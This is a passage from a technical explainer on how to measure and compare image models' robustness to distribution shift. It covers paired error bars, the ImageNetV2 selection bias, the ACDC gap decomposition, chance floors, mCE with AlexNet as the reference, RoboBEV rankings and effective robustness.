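SE(gap) = √[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ]

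This gives √(0.1075/500), or about 1.5 points, and an interval of plus or minus 2.9 points. The gap now lies between 2.1 and 7.9 points, which is good evidence of a loss. An evaluator with separate sets would need about 1,600 images in each to reach the same precision.

For any two results A and B, Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). A scene that is difficult when clean tends to be difficult when shifted, so the two results vary together, and subtracting them removes the shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses this rule to compare two language models on the same questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors for such comparisons whenever practical. Both papers compare two models, but the same algebra applies to one model tested under clean and shifted conditions.

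*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises authors to report an interval on the paired difference instead of giving each score its own error bar and checking whether the bars overlap. In the example, the clean interval (76.5% to 83.5%) overlaps the shifted one (71.2% to 78.8%), although the matched data show a clear loss.

These formulas assume that the scenes are independent, but driving images rarely are. Consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same street, and the 75 corrupted versions of an ImageNet-C photograph all share one subject. Treating such images as independent makes the interval too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for groups of related questions, and the same method works for frames from one drive.

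For mAP, which is not an average of per-image scores, the evaluator can use a bootstrap. The evaluator draws whole drives at random with replacement, recalculates the clean and shifted mAP on the drawn images, and subtracts to get the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

A precisely measured score can still be compared with a poor baseline. ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 images, so chance would change a model's accuracy on it by at most about one point in 95% of samples. More images would shrink this margin, but they would not remove the 11.3-point difference between ResNet-152's two clean scores.

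### Matching the labels and the mix

A shifted test set often covers only some of the classes a model was trained on. Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories is tested on a shifted set with 200 of them. It scores 76% on clean images of all 1,000 categories, 88% on clean images of the 200, and 60% on the shifted images. The gap is 16 points against the full clean set and 28 points against the matching subset. The 28-point gap is the right measure because both scores cover the same categories. The 16-point gap understates the drop because the 200 categories are easier than the full set. If they were harder and the model scored 65% on their clean images, the proper gap would be 5 points, and comparing with the full set would overstate the drop.

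The evaluator also has to decide which answers the model may give. If it can choose only among the 200 categories, it can't mistake a dog for a breed outside them, so its accuracy rises. The clean test needs the same restriction. Otherwise the gap between the two results will understate the damage from the shift.

Label definitions can differ between datasets even when the class names look similar. Cityscapes, for example, has separate classes for "person" and "rider", so a model trained on it would lose points for calling a cyclist a rider in a dataset that labels cyclists as people. ACDC avoids this problem by using the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

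The proportions matter too. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications and divided each into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. They treat the training and test data as mixtures of these domains in different proportions. For accuracy, this means that

overall accuracy = sum over domains of (share of the domain × accuracy in the domain)

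so the total can fall even if the model does equally well in every domain as before. One of the ten datasets asks models to identify land use in satellite images. Koh and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. If 80% of the clean images came from the Americas and 20% from Africa, the overall accuracy would be 50.8%. With the proportions reversed in the shifted set, it would be 37.3%. The gap would be 13.5 points, although nothing had changed within either region.

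An evaluator can remove this effect by calculating accuracy separately for each region and giving the regions the same weights in both datasets. Mean average precision already does this for classes, since each class counts equally. But weighting classes equally cannot correct for differences within a class, such as cars that are farther away in one dataset than in the other.

### When the new images are harder: ImageNetV2

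Recht and colleagues wanted to find out whether years of tuning models on the same ImageNet test images had inflated the scores. They gathered new photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, around the same time as the original images. Then they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to select the pictures that showed a named category. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. For each of the 1,000 categories, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

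Models nevertheless lost between 11 and 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

original accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the benefit a model gets from its developers' tuning on the original test images. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images, and it is the most likely cause of the drop. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, and Recht and colleagues consider tuning an unlikely cause because later models followed more rounds of tuning yet tended to lose slightly less accuracy.

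To test this explanation, they built two more test sets from the same candidate pool. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to the original set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
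| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, but changing the rule for choosing among correctly labelled photographs still moved average accuracy by about 14 points. This is roughly the full range in accuracy among the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet and outperformed it.

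The first row of the table is puzzling, however, because ImageNetV2 has a slightly higher selection frequency than the original set, so its images should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to the way selection frequencies were matched. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured frequency depended partly on chance. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates from Flickr had not. So when a candidate and an ImageNet image had the same measured frequency, the candidate's was more likely to have been inflated by generous workers.

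Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose somebody tosses a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of their next tosses will come up tails.

They also give a simple model of the process. It assumes that the true selection frequencies of ImageNet images and Flickr candidates follow two related bell-like curves with parameters α and β. If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a blend of the two populations:

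matched set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr candidates

With ten workers and α and β both equal to 2, the blend is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% Flickr-like. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers. The real distributions are more complicated, so these percentages only illustrate how the bias changes with the number of workers.

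Engstrom and colleagues then collected judgements from 40 new workers for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder to recognise. When they repeated the matching on the older data with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their account predicts.

Finally, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what the drop would have been if the two sets had truly matched. Using the 40-worker frequencies directly reduced the drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still noisy, so they tried two corrections for the remaining bias. The jackknife, a standard correction based on leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

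By this last estimate, selection bias accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The exact share depends on modelling assumptions, but it is at least half of the drop under all three methods. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the true share is larger, because their model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others. After the correction, it is no longer clear that better models lose less accuracy, which weakens the argument that tuning played no part.

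Later work suggests that the sets also differ in how many of their images have more than one valid label. ImageNet accepts one label per image, so a classifier that answers "desk" for a picture labelled "keyboard" is marked wrong even if both are in view. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of ImageNetV2 images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the greater share of such images in ImageNetV2. This explanation may overlap with the selection bias, since workers might disagree more about cluttered pictures, so the two can't simply be added together.

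Models do score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, as originally measured. But most of this drop seems to come from images that are harder or have several valid labels, so it is much weaker evidence of how models cope with new images of equal difficulty.

### A model trained in the target conditions

Evaluators rarely have selection frequencies for fog or snow. They can instead estimate how hard a shifted test set is by training another model in the shifted conditions and testing it there. When data divide into domains, as in WILDS, several comparisons are possible:

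- the same model on new data from its training domains, which is the ordinary clean baseline but leaves differences in difficulty uncorrected;
- a model trained on the target domains and tested on the same shifted images, which holds difficulty fixed;
- a model trained on a mixture of old and target domains, which helps when the target domains have too little data of their own;
- the average over all domains against the worst one, which suits cases where every domain appeared in training but some were rare.

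ACDC reports results for most of these comparisons. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap ratio used for boxes, computed here on the region each class covers and averaged over classes. HRNet, a segmentation network, was trained on Cityscapes, whose images show normal conditions. It scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC's images of adverse conditions. Another HRNet, trained on ACDC, scored 75.0 on the adverse images.

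If P(X→Y) is the score of a model trained on X and tested on Y, with C for Cityscapes and A for ACDC, the gap splits into two parts:

P(C→C) − P(C→A) = [P(A→A) − P(C→A)] + [P(C→C) − P(A→A)]

The first bracket is the 39.7-point loss from training in the wrong conditions. The second is the 5.4 points by which ACDC remains harder even for a model trained on it. Together they make up the full gap of 45.1 points. The same calculation works for each condition, always with 80.4 as the clean score.

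| Condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Full gap | Loss from unfamiliar conditions | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 5.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 59.8 | 44.7 | 15.1 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 35.6 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 45.3 | 41.2 | 4.1 |

Night has the largest gap, and about a quarter of it remains after training on suitable images, compared with less than a tenth of the gap in rain. A developer could therefore expect to recover most of the loss in rain by collecting rainy images, but night driving may also need a better camera or a better network.

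The split depends on how well the comparison model was trained on the target conditions, because too little training data makes those conditions look harder than they are. According to the supplement by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 65.1 on Cityscapes and 38.0 on ACDC, a gap of 27.1 points. After training on the whole ACDC training set, it scored 55.3, which attributes 17.3 points of the gap to unfamiliar conditions. With only 200 ACDC training images it scored 49.3, which would attribute 11.3 points, and with 100 it scored 47.1, which would attribute 9.1.

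When trained on both datasets, HRNet scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, a difference of 6.4 points. After this training, unfamiliarity with either kind of image should explain little of the difference, which is close to the 5.4 points of remaining difficulty found above.

Gaps from WILDS itself need some care for a different reason. Koh and colleagues accepted only datasets whose shifts substantially reduced performance. They left out object recognition in BDD100K across locations, for example, because the shift caused no such drop. The benchmark is good for developing more robust models, but it cannot show how often a change of location or hospital reduces performance.

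### Human accuracy as a ceiling

Some shifted images contain too little information for anyone to interpret. A model that loses 25 points in dense fog should worry its developers less if people lose 20 points on the same images than if they lose none. Where human results exist for both conditions, an evaluator can subtract one gap from the other:

excess gap = model's gap − human gap

For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 55% and human accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the excess gap is 10 points.

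Recht and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. Besides ImageNetV2, they built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. Models scored between 3 and 15 points lower on the new set than on the original. The researchers also tested people on the images that models most often got wrong. Average human accuracy was about the same on the original and new images, which suggests that the new images were harder only for the models. Recht and colleagues describe this as a first step, and it covers only one simple task.

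Human accuracy is harder to measure when the task requires special knowledge. Few people can name all of ImageNet's dog breeds, so a low human score may reflect ignorance of the categories rather than the limits of eyesight. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an earlier study that addressed this by having five experts review human and model predictions on 1,000 images. That study does not provide a human ceiling for fog or snow, which would require repeating the review on shifted images.

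ACDC offers a partial substitute. Its annotators could consult an image of the same scene in normal conditions while labelling the adverse one, so the correct labels include things that are hardly visible in the dark. They also marked the regions of the adverse image whose content was uncertain. DeepLabv3+, a later version of DeepLab, scored 59.2 at night under ordinary scoring after training on ACDC's night images. The score rose to 67.1 under a method that rewards flagging uncertain regions, using the annotators' marks as the flags. For the version trained and tested on rain, the score rose only from 73.5 to 75.0. Up to about 8 points of the model's shortfall at night may therefore come from regions that people could not confidently identify.

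A system can exceed this "ceiling". For example, a car with radar can detect objects in fog that no driver would see, and a developer may reasonably want it to.

### Chance and no-image floors

A model can score well above zero without using the image. Random guessing between two classes is right about 50% of the time. If a two-class classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the relative drop is 22%, but the classifier has lost half of its 40-point advantage over guessing.

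To correct for this, let F be the floor, meaning the score that is available without any visual information. The useful part of the clean score is P(clean) − F, and the useful part of the shifted score is P(shifted) − F. Subtracting one from the other gives the ordinary gap, because F cancels. The floor only makes a difference once the evaluator expresses the loss as a share of the useful clean score:

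floor-corrected gap = [P(clean) − P(shifted)] / [P(clean) − F]

This is the relative drop measured from F instead of zero. For the two-class classifier, it is 20/40, or 50%. A drop of 100% means the image no longer helps the model.

F does not cancel if the clean and shifted sets have different floors. Suppose half of the clean images in a medical test show a tumour but only a tenth of the shifted ones do. A program that always answers "no tumour" would score 50% on the clean images and 90% on the shifted ones. A model that scores 85% and 88% therefore goes from 35 points above the floor to 2 points below it, even though its ordinary gap of −3 points looks like an improvement.

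Guessing can be too low a floor for models that answer questions about images, because they can often work out an answer from the wording alone. *VLM-RobustBench* measures this by asking the question without the image. It calls the clean score minus this no-image score the "visual gain", and the floor-corrected gap "relative corruption error" (a different quantity from the measure of the same name that Wang and colleagues list).

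The benchmark uses two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench questions depend heavily on the pictures, while MMMU-Pro questions require expert reasoning and have ten possible answers. For each set, the table shows the results of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, under whichever of the 133 image alterations lowered its performance most.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4% | 31.5% |
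| Accuracy without the image | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Accuracy under the worst alteration | 62.1% | 24.1% |
| Robustness gap | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative drop | 29.8% | 23.5% |
| Floor-corrected gap | 54.6% | 104.2% |

The model is more robust on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench by the ordinary gap and the relative drop, but less robust by the floor-corrected gap. The worst alteration removed about half of the benefit of the picture on MMBench and all of it on MMMU-Pro, where the picture had added only 7.1 points. If the floor were instead the 10% expected from guessing among ten possible answers, the corrected gap on MMMU-Pro would be only 34%.

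*VLM-RobustBench* describes alterations with a corrected gap above 100% as "truly adversarial", because the model does worse than it would without the image. The evidence for this seems thin. The MMMU-Pro sample contains 532 questions, so the difference between 24.4% and 24.1% is about two questions. Picking the worst of 133 alterations also favours results that were low by chance.

A small visual gain makes the corrected gap unstable and can also make ordinary losses look large. Averaged over all 133 alterations, the corrected gap of another model, Gemma-3-12B, was 6.4% on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro. Multiplying these gaps by the model's visual gains of 44.1 and 10.8 percentage points gives average losses of 2.8 points on MMBench and 2.6 on MMMU-Pro. The losses were nearly equal, but the loss on MMMU-Pro was a much larger share of what the images had contributed.

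## What happens when a score is divided by another model's errors?

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, mislabels 56.5% of ImageNet photographs when ImageNet-C's program brightens them and 92.3% when it adds impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture. A classifier with a 60% error rate on both would be slightly worse than AlexNet on the brightened photographs and far better on the noisy ones, but a plain average of error rates would count the two results the same.

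To allow for such differences in difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each type of corruption by those of a reference model, AlexNet, on the same type. They then average these ratios over the types to get their summary score. Their ratio differs from the error ratio, which divides a model's shifted error by its own clean error.

### Corruption error, worked through for JPEG compression

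Let E(c, s) be a model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s, and let "ref" mark the reference model. The scores are:

- corruption error: CE(c) = [sum over s of E(c, s)] / [sum over s of E_ref(c, s)]
- mean corruption error: mCE = the average of CE(c) over the 15 types
- relative corruption error: relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(c, s) − E(clean))] / [sum over s of (E_ref(c, s) − E_ref(clean))]
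- relative mCE = the average of relative CE(c) over the 15 types

Researchers usually multiply all four scores by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on each. Lower scores are better. Corruption error compares two models' results on shifted data and ignores their clean performance. Relative corruption error compares their robustness gaps, since the rise in a model's error rate equals the fall in its accuracy.

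ResNet-50 is a much more accurate classifier than AlexNet, with a clean error rate of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Averaged over the five severities of JPEG compression, the error rate is 60.7% for AlexNet and about 46.7% for ResNet-50.

1. The corruption error is 46.7 / 60.7 = 0.77, or 77.
2. ResNet-50's error rate rises by 46.7 − 23.9 = 22.8 points.
3. AlexNet's rises by 60.7 − 43.5 = 17.2 points.
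4. The relative corruption error is 22.8 / 17.2 = 1.33, or 133. (The published value is 132, because the inputs here are rounded.)

So ResNet-50 makes 23% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but compression costs it about a third more accuracy.

### Better on corrupted images, but no smaller a gap

Hendrycks and Dietterich used these scores to test whether several years of progress in image classification had also made classifiers more robust. The table compares classifiers from the start and end of that period. To get the average corrupted error, each published corruption error is multiplied by AlexNet's error rate for that corruption type, and the results are averaged. The gap and retention are calculated from that average.

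| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on corrupted images | 78.9% | 61.0% |
| Robustness gap | 35.4 points | 37.1 points |
| Retention | 37% | 51% |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Both results are correct, because ResNet-50 is 19.6 points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images and 17.9 points more accurate on corrupted ones, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy grew by 1.7 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the improvement under corruption came from better accuracy in general, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

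That conclusion depends on counting lost points. By retention, which rose from 37% to 51%, ResNet-50 is clearly the more robust of the two.

The average also hides large differences between corruption types. ResNet-50 loses fewer points than AlexNet on five of the 15, including brightness (a relative corruption error of 62) and fog (79). It loses more on the other ten, above all on elastic stretching (146).

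The finding does not hold for better classifiers in general. In the same experiments, DenseNet-121 had a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) were both lower. ResNeXt-101 had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

Scores have fallen a long way since then. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports an mCE of 22.0 for a model that adapts itself to unlabelled corrupted images during the test. This is easier than the original task, in which the model cannot adapt. The paper writes the result as 22.0% and says that it approaches the baseline's clean error of 11.6%, but the 22.0% is a percentage of AlexNet's errors and corresponds to an error rate of roughly 17%.

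### Does it matter which model is the reference?

The choice of reference model can change how models rank on the average score, because dividing by the reference's errors also sets how much each corruption type counts. It can't change their order within a single type, where every model's errors have the same divisor. Hendrycks and Dietterich's claim that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is always wrong, is therefore true only within a type.

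With AlexNet as the reference, one extra point of error adds 1/56.5 to the sum of corruption errors under brightness and 1/92.3 under impulse noise, so a brightness error counts 1.6 times as much as a noise error. ResNet-50's error rates on the two are about 32.2% and 76.6%, so if it were the reference, a brightness error would count 2.4 times as much. If the reference were the imaginary model that is always wrong, the two would count equally, and the mCE would be the plain average error.

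Suppose a benchmark contains only brightness and noise corruptions, and model B's error rate is 3 points higher than model A's under brightness but 6 points lower under noise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error under brightness | 30% | 33% |
| Error under impulse noise | 75% | 69% |
| Plain average error | 52.5% | 51.0% |
| mCE with AlexNet as reference | 67.2 | 66.6 |
| mCE with ResNet-50 as reference | 95.5 | 96.3 |

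B ranks ahead when AlexNet is the reference and A ranks ahead when ResNet-50 is, though neither model's results have changed. This reversal can happen only if the two models have similar averages and different strengths. A model that is better on every corruption type ranks ahead with any reference.

There is no particular reason to think AlexNet's weights are right, since they only reflect how one old network fails. They also limit the penalty for some failures. A model that got every image wrong would have a corruption error of 177 under brightness but only 108 under impulse noise, because AlexNet is already wrong so often on noisy images.

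Dividing by AlexNet's errors also does not always adjust for how hard a corruption is for another network. SqueezeNet, a very small network with about the same clean accuracy as AlexNet, has a corruption error between 97 and 109 on 14 of the 15 corruption types but 134 on JPEG compression.

### When the reference barely degrades

Relative corruption error is more fragile because it divides by the increase in the reference model's error rate, not by the whole error rate. AlexNet's error rate rises by 48.8 points under impulse noise but by only 13.0 under brightness, so one more point of error adds 2.0 to a model's relative corruption error for noise and 7.7 for brightness. On JPEG compression, where AlexNet's error rate rises by 17.2 points, SqueezeNet has a corruption error of 134 but a relative corruption error of 229.

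The small divisors also affect the historical result. The three corruption types that hurt AlexNet least are brightness, elastic stretching and JPEG compression. Excluding the last two lowers ResNet-50's relative mCE from 105.0 to 99.8, and excluding brightness as well raises it to 102.9. The finding that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50 holds in each case, but the evidence is too weak to say that ResNet-50 is less robust.

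The relative score is undefined if the reference model does not degrade at all, and it changes sign if the reference improves. YOLO11m, for example, did slightly better in fog than in clear weather. If it were the reference, another model that lost 10 points in fog would get a large negative score, which would normally mean that fog had helped that model.

### One benchmark name, several sets of images

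Two mCE scores are comparable only if they use the same images and the same reference model, and ImageNet-C scores often use different images. The released dataset consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. Other researchers run the corruption program themselves and give the model the altered image without saving it as a JPEG first.

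*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference for another image classifier, Inception v3. It tested one version trained on ordinary images and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, uncompressed | 40.3% | 67.5% |
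| Gaussian noise, released JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Mildest contrast change, uncompressed | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Mildest contrast change, released JPEG files | 62.5% | 63.9% |

Training on noise improved accuracy on noisy images by 27.2 points when the images were uncompressed, but by only 3.7 points on the released files, which are compressed. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to handle one exact kind of noise, and compression turned it into another. Under the mildest contrast change, which version of the model was better depended on the file format.

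*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) introduces Patch Gaussian, a training method that adds noise to a randomly placed square of each training image, and reports two versions of mCE. The "original" mCE is computed from the released files and divides by AlexNet's errors. The other is computed from uncompressed images, divides by the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50, and covers only 12 corruption types, leaving out glass blur, motion blur and snow.

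| | Released files, AlexNet as reference, 15 types | Uncompressed, ResNet-50 as reference, 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, ordinary training | 67.5 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian training | 71.4 | 87.2 |

ResNet-200, a deeper version of ResNet-50, wins on the first score and narrowly loses to the Patch Gaussian model on the second. The results for individual types suggest that this reversal comes from the uncompressed images and the shorter list of types, rather than the change of reference. On the released files, ResNet-200 makes fewer errors on 13 of the 15 types and is only just behind on the other two, so no plausible reference would rank it second. On the uncompressed images, it still leads on all nine types other than noise. The Patch Gaussian model wins overall because it is far ahead on the three noise types, with corruption errors of about 58 against 87. Compression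 had hidden most of this advantage. The shorter list of types also raises the share of noise from a fifth of the score to a quarter.

On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Lopes and colleagues test two architectures and divide each one's errors by those of its own reference model. Patch Gaussian scores 79.7 on one architecture and 71.3 on the other. Each score measures how much the training method improved that architecture, which was the purpose of the experiment. Because the divisors differ, the scores don't show which of the two trained models makes fewer errors.

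Taori and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the compressed and uncompressed versions of a corruption as separate tests. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, also note that researchers have used slightly different versions of ImageNet-C. They name the paper that supplied their images and AlexNet's error rates, and they report the plain average error beside the mCE. Reporting the average as well seems best, because a reader can interpret it without knowing anything about AlexNet, although comparing averages between papers still requires the same images.

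### RoboBEV: a driving benchmark with a different reference

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same scores to self-driving cars. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, mainly tests detectors that combine images from several cameras on a car into a map seen from above and locate objects on it in three dimensions. The benchmark applies eight corruptions, each at three severities, to the nuScenes driving dataset. Six alter the images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and reduced colour depth. The other two remove the images from some cameras or drop frames at random.

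The performance measure is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mean average precision with errors in an object's position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Xie and colleagues treat 1 − NDS as the error and use DETR3D, an influential early detector of this kind, as the reference:

CE(c) = [sum over s of (1 − NDS(c, s))] / [sum over s of (1 − NDS_DETR3D(c, s))]

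They also report a resilience rate, which is the same as retention and needs no reference model. Averaging each score over the eight corruptions gives mCE and the mean resilience rate, mRR. These two averages rank PolarFormer (with a ResNet-101 backbone) and SOLOFusion (the "fusion" version, which uses earlier frames as well as the current one) in opposite orders. The corrupted NDS below is the clean NDS multiplied by mRR.

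| Detector | Clean NDS | Average corrupted NDS | mCE | mRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.299 | 100 | 70.8% |
| PolarFormer | 0.460 | 0.326 | 96.1 | 70.9% |
| SOLOFusion | 0.538 | 0.347 | 92.9 | 64.5% |

SOLOFusion is better by mCE and PolarFormer by mRR. SOLOFusion loses a larger share of its score, but its score on clean data is so much higher that it still detects objects better on average under corruption. mCE is more useful for choosing between the two across these eight conditions, because it depends on the score under corruption.

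SOLOFusion has the lowest mCE of all the camera-only detectors in the benchmark, but mCE alone would be a poor guide for a snowy region. In snow, SOLOFusion's corruption error is 106.6, so it does worse than the reference model, while PolarFormer's is 95.2. Their scores in snow are about 0.14 and 0.23, respectively.

The corruption error can also understate a severe drop in performance. The smaller version of BEVerse, Swin-T, keeps only 12.7% of its clean score in darkness, for an NDS of about 0.06. Its corruption error is 130. Even a detector that scored zero would get only 139, because the metric divides by DETR3D's error, which is 0.72 in darkness.

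A close ranking in RoboBEV reverses under another reference. BEVFormer (base) has an mCE of 97.97 and SOLOFusion (long) has 97.99. If a pre-trained version of BEVDet replaced DETR3D as the reference, their scores would be 87.44 and 87.32. Both differences are tiny, so it is sensible to treat the two detectors as tied, though a leaderboard sorted by mCE would still rank one above the other.

Xie and colleagues do not report a relative mCE, which would exaggerate how fragile BEVerse (Swin-T) is compared with DETR3D. Under the brightness corruption, DETR3D loses only 0.022 NDS and BEVerse loses 0.201, so BEVerse's relative corruption error would be about 900. Averaged over the eight corruptions, its relative mCE would be about 313, with brightness and fog contributing 60% of the total. Yet BEVerse's average loss in NDS is only 1.9 times DETR3D's. The rest of its apparent fragility comes from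 dividing by DETR3D's very small losses under brightness and fog.

### The reference has to fit the question

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the choice of reference, although it measures the clean accuracy that classifiers lose through adversarial training, not their performance under shift. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy between these classifiers and three choices of undefended reference model, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories.

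| Undefended reference | ImageNet (30 defended models) | CIFAR-100 (38 defended models) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on a public leaderboard | −17.9 points | −29.5 points |
| Median model on the leaderboard | −9.5 points | −24.3 points |
| Model with the same or a related architecture | −8.5 points | −17.5 points |

The defended models are the same in every row, but on ImageNet their apparent loss of accuracy is more than twice as large in the first row as in the last. The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 91.0% and the median one 82.6%, and this 8.4-point gap accounts for the whole difference between the first two rows. Subtracting one common reference shifts every defended model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order, unlike the division in mCE. A matched reference differs from model to model, so it can change the order.

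The first row is the relevant one for someone who could deploy any available classifier, since it gives the accuracy they would forgo. But the leaderboard's best model may also have a stronger architecture or more training data, so a researcher who wants to know how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself needs the matched comparison. The same distinction applies to corruption tests. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 is the right reference for measuring how a new training method affects a ResNet-50, while AlexNet only provides a common scale.

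For 94 of the 184 models with an architecture-matched reference, *VanillaBench* had to use a related architecture because nobody had published an undefended result for the exact one. This makes those references less reliable. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but only ten of the 38 on CIFAR-100 are. Counting only those ten lowers the average gap from the reference from 17.5 points to 14.0. Some of that difference may be due to poor matches among the other 28, and some to the ten being different models.

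## How much of the gap does clean accuracy predict?

Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical classifiers whose accuracy falls under a distribution shift, one from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The first loses less accuracy, but the second is more accurate under the shift, so which one is more robust depends on the definition.

In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define robustness as consistency between a model's results on training data and on test data. They count even a model that does very poorly on both as robust.

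Taori and colleagues also prefer the 80% model, but for a different reason. They treat clean accuracy as a confounder, because models that do better on clean images usually do better on shifted ones too. So they compare each model's accuracy on shifted images with what is normal for models with the same clean accuracy. The gap alone doesn't show whether a 5-point drop is typical of models that start at 80% or unusually small.

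### Closing the gap by getting worse

Experiments by Yang and colleagues show why a narrower gap is weak evidence of improvement. Their method keeps the early pathways of a network that corruption disturbs least and fills the remaining places with altered copies. They tested several versions on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, varying the measure of disturbance (the l1 norm or SVCCA) and the limit on how many pathways to keep.

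| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2% | 32.9% | 36.3 points |
| Disturbance measured by l1 norm | 67.4% | 36.8% | 30.6 points |
| Disturbance measured by SVCCA | 69.6% | 33.2% | 36.4 points |
| Only 5% of pathways kept | 59.0% | 28.2% | 30.8 points |

The l1 version narrows the gap by 5.7 points, but almost a third of that, 1.8 points, comes from lower accuracy on clean images. The other 3.9 points come from higher accuracy on corrupted ones. The version that keeps 5% of the pathways narrows the gap by nearly as much, 5.5 points, although it is less accurate on both kinds of image. The SVCCA version is slightly more accurate on both, but its gap is slightly wider.

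Some of these differences could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated their method with eight random seeds, accuracy on corrupted images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight runs beat ordinary training, but the range is too wide to say much about which way of measuring disturbance is best. The accuracy of the 5% version falls well outside this range.

Retention handles this case better than the gap does. It is 47.5% for ordinary training, 47.8% for the 5% version and 54.6% for the l1 version. But retention can also mislead, since the detector trained only on stylized images had higher retention than the ordinary one despite scoring lower on both clean and corrupted images.

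### Subtracting the expected result

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's shifted accuracy and the shifted accuracy that its clean accuracy predicts. To calculate it, an evaluator first tests a collection of standard models, meaning models without any special robustness training, on the clean and shifted sets. The next step is to convert each accuracy x to the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

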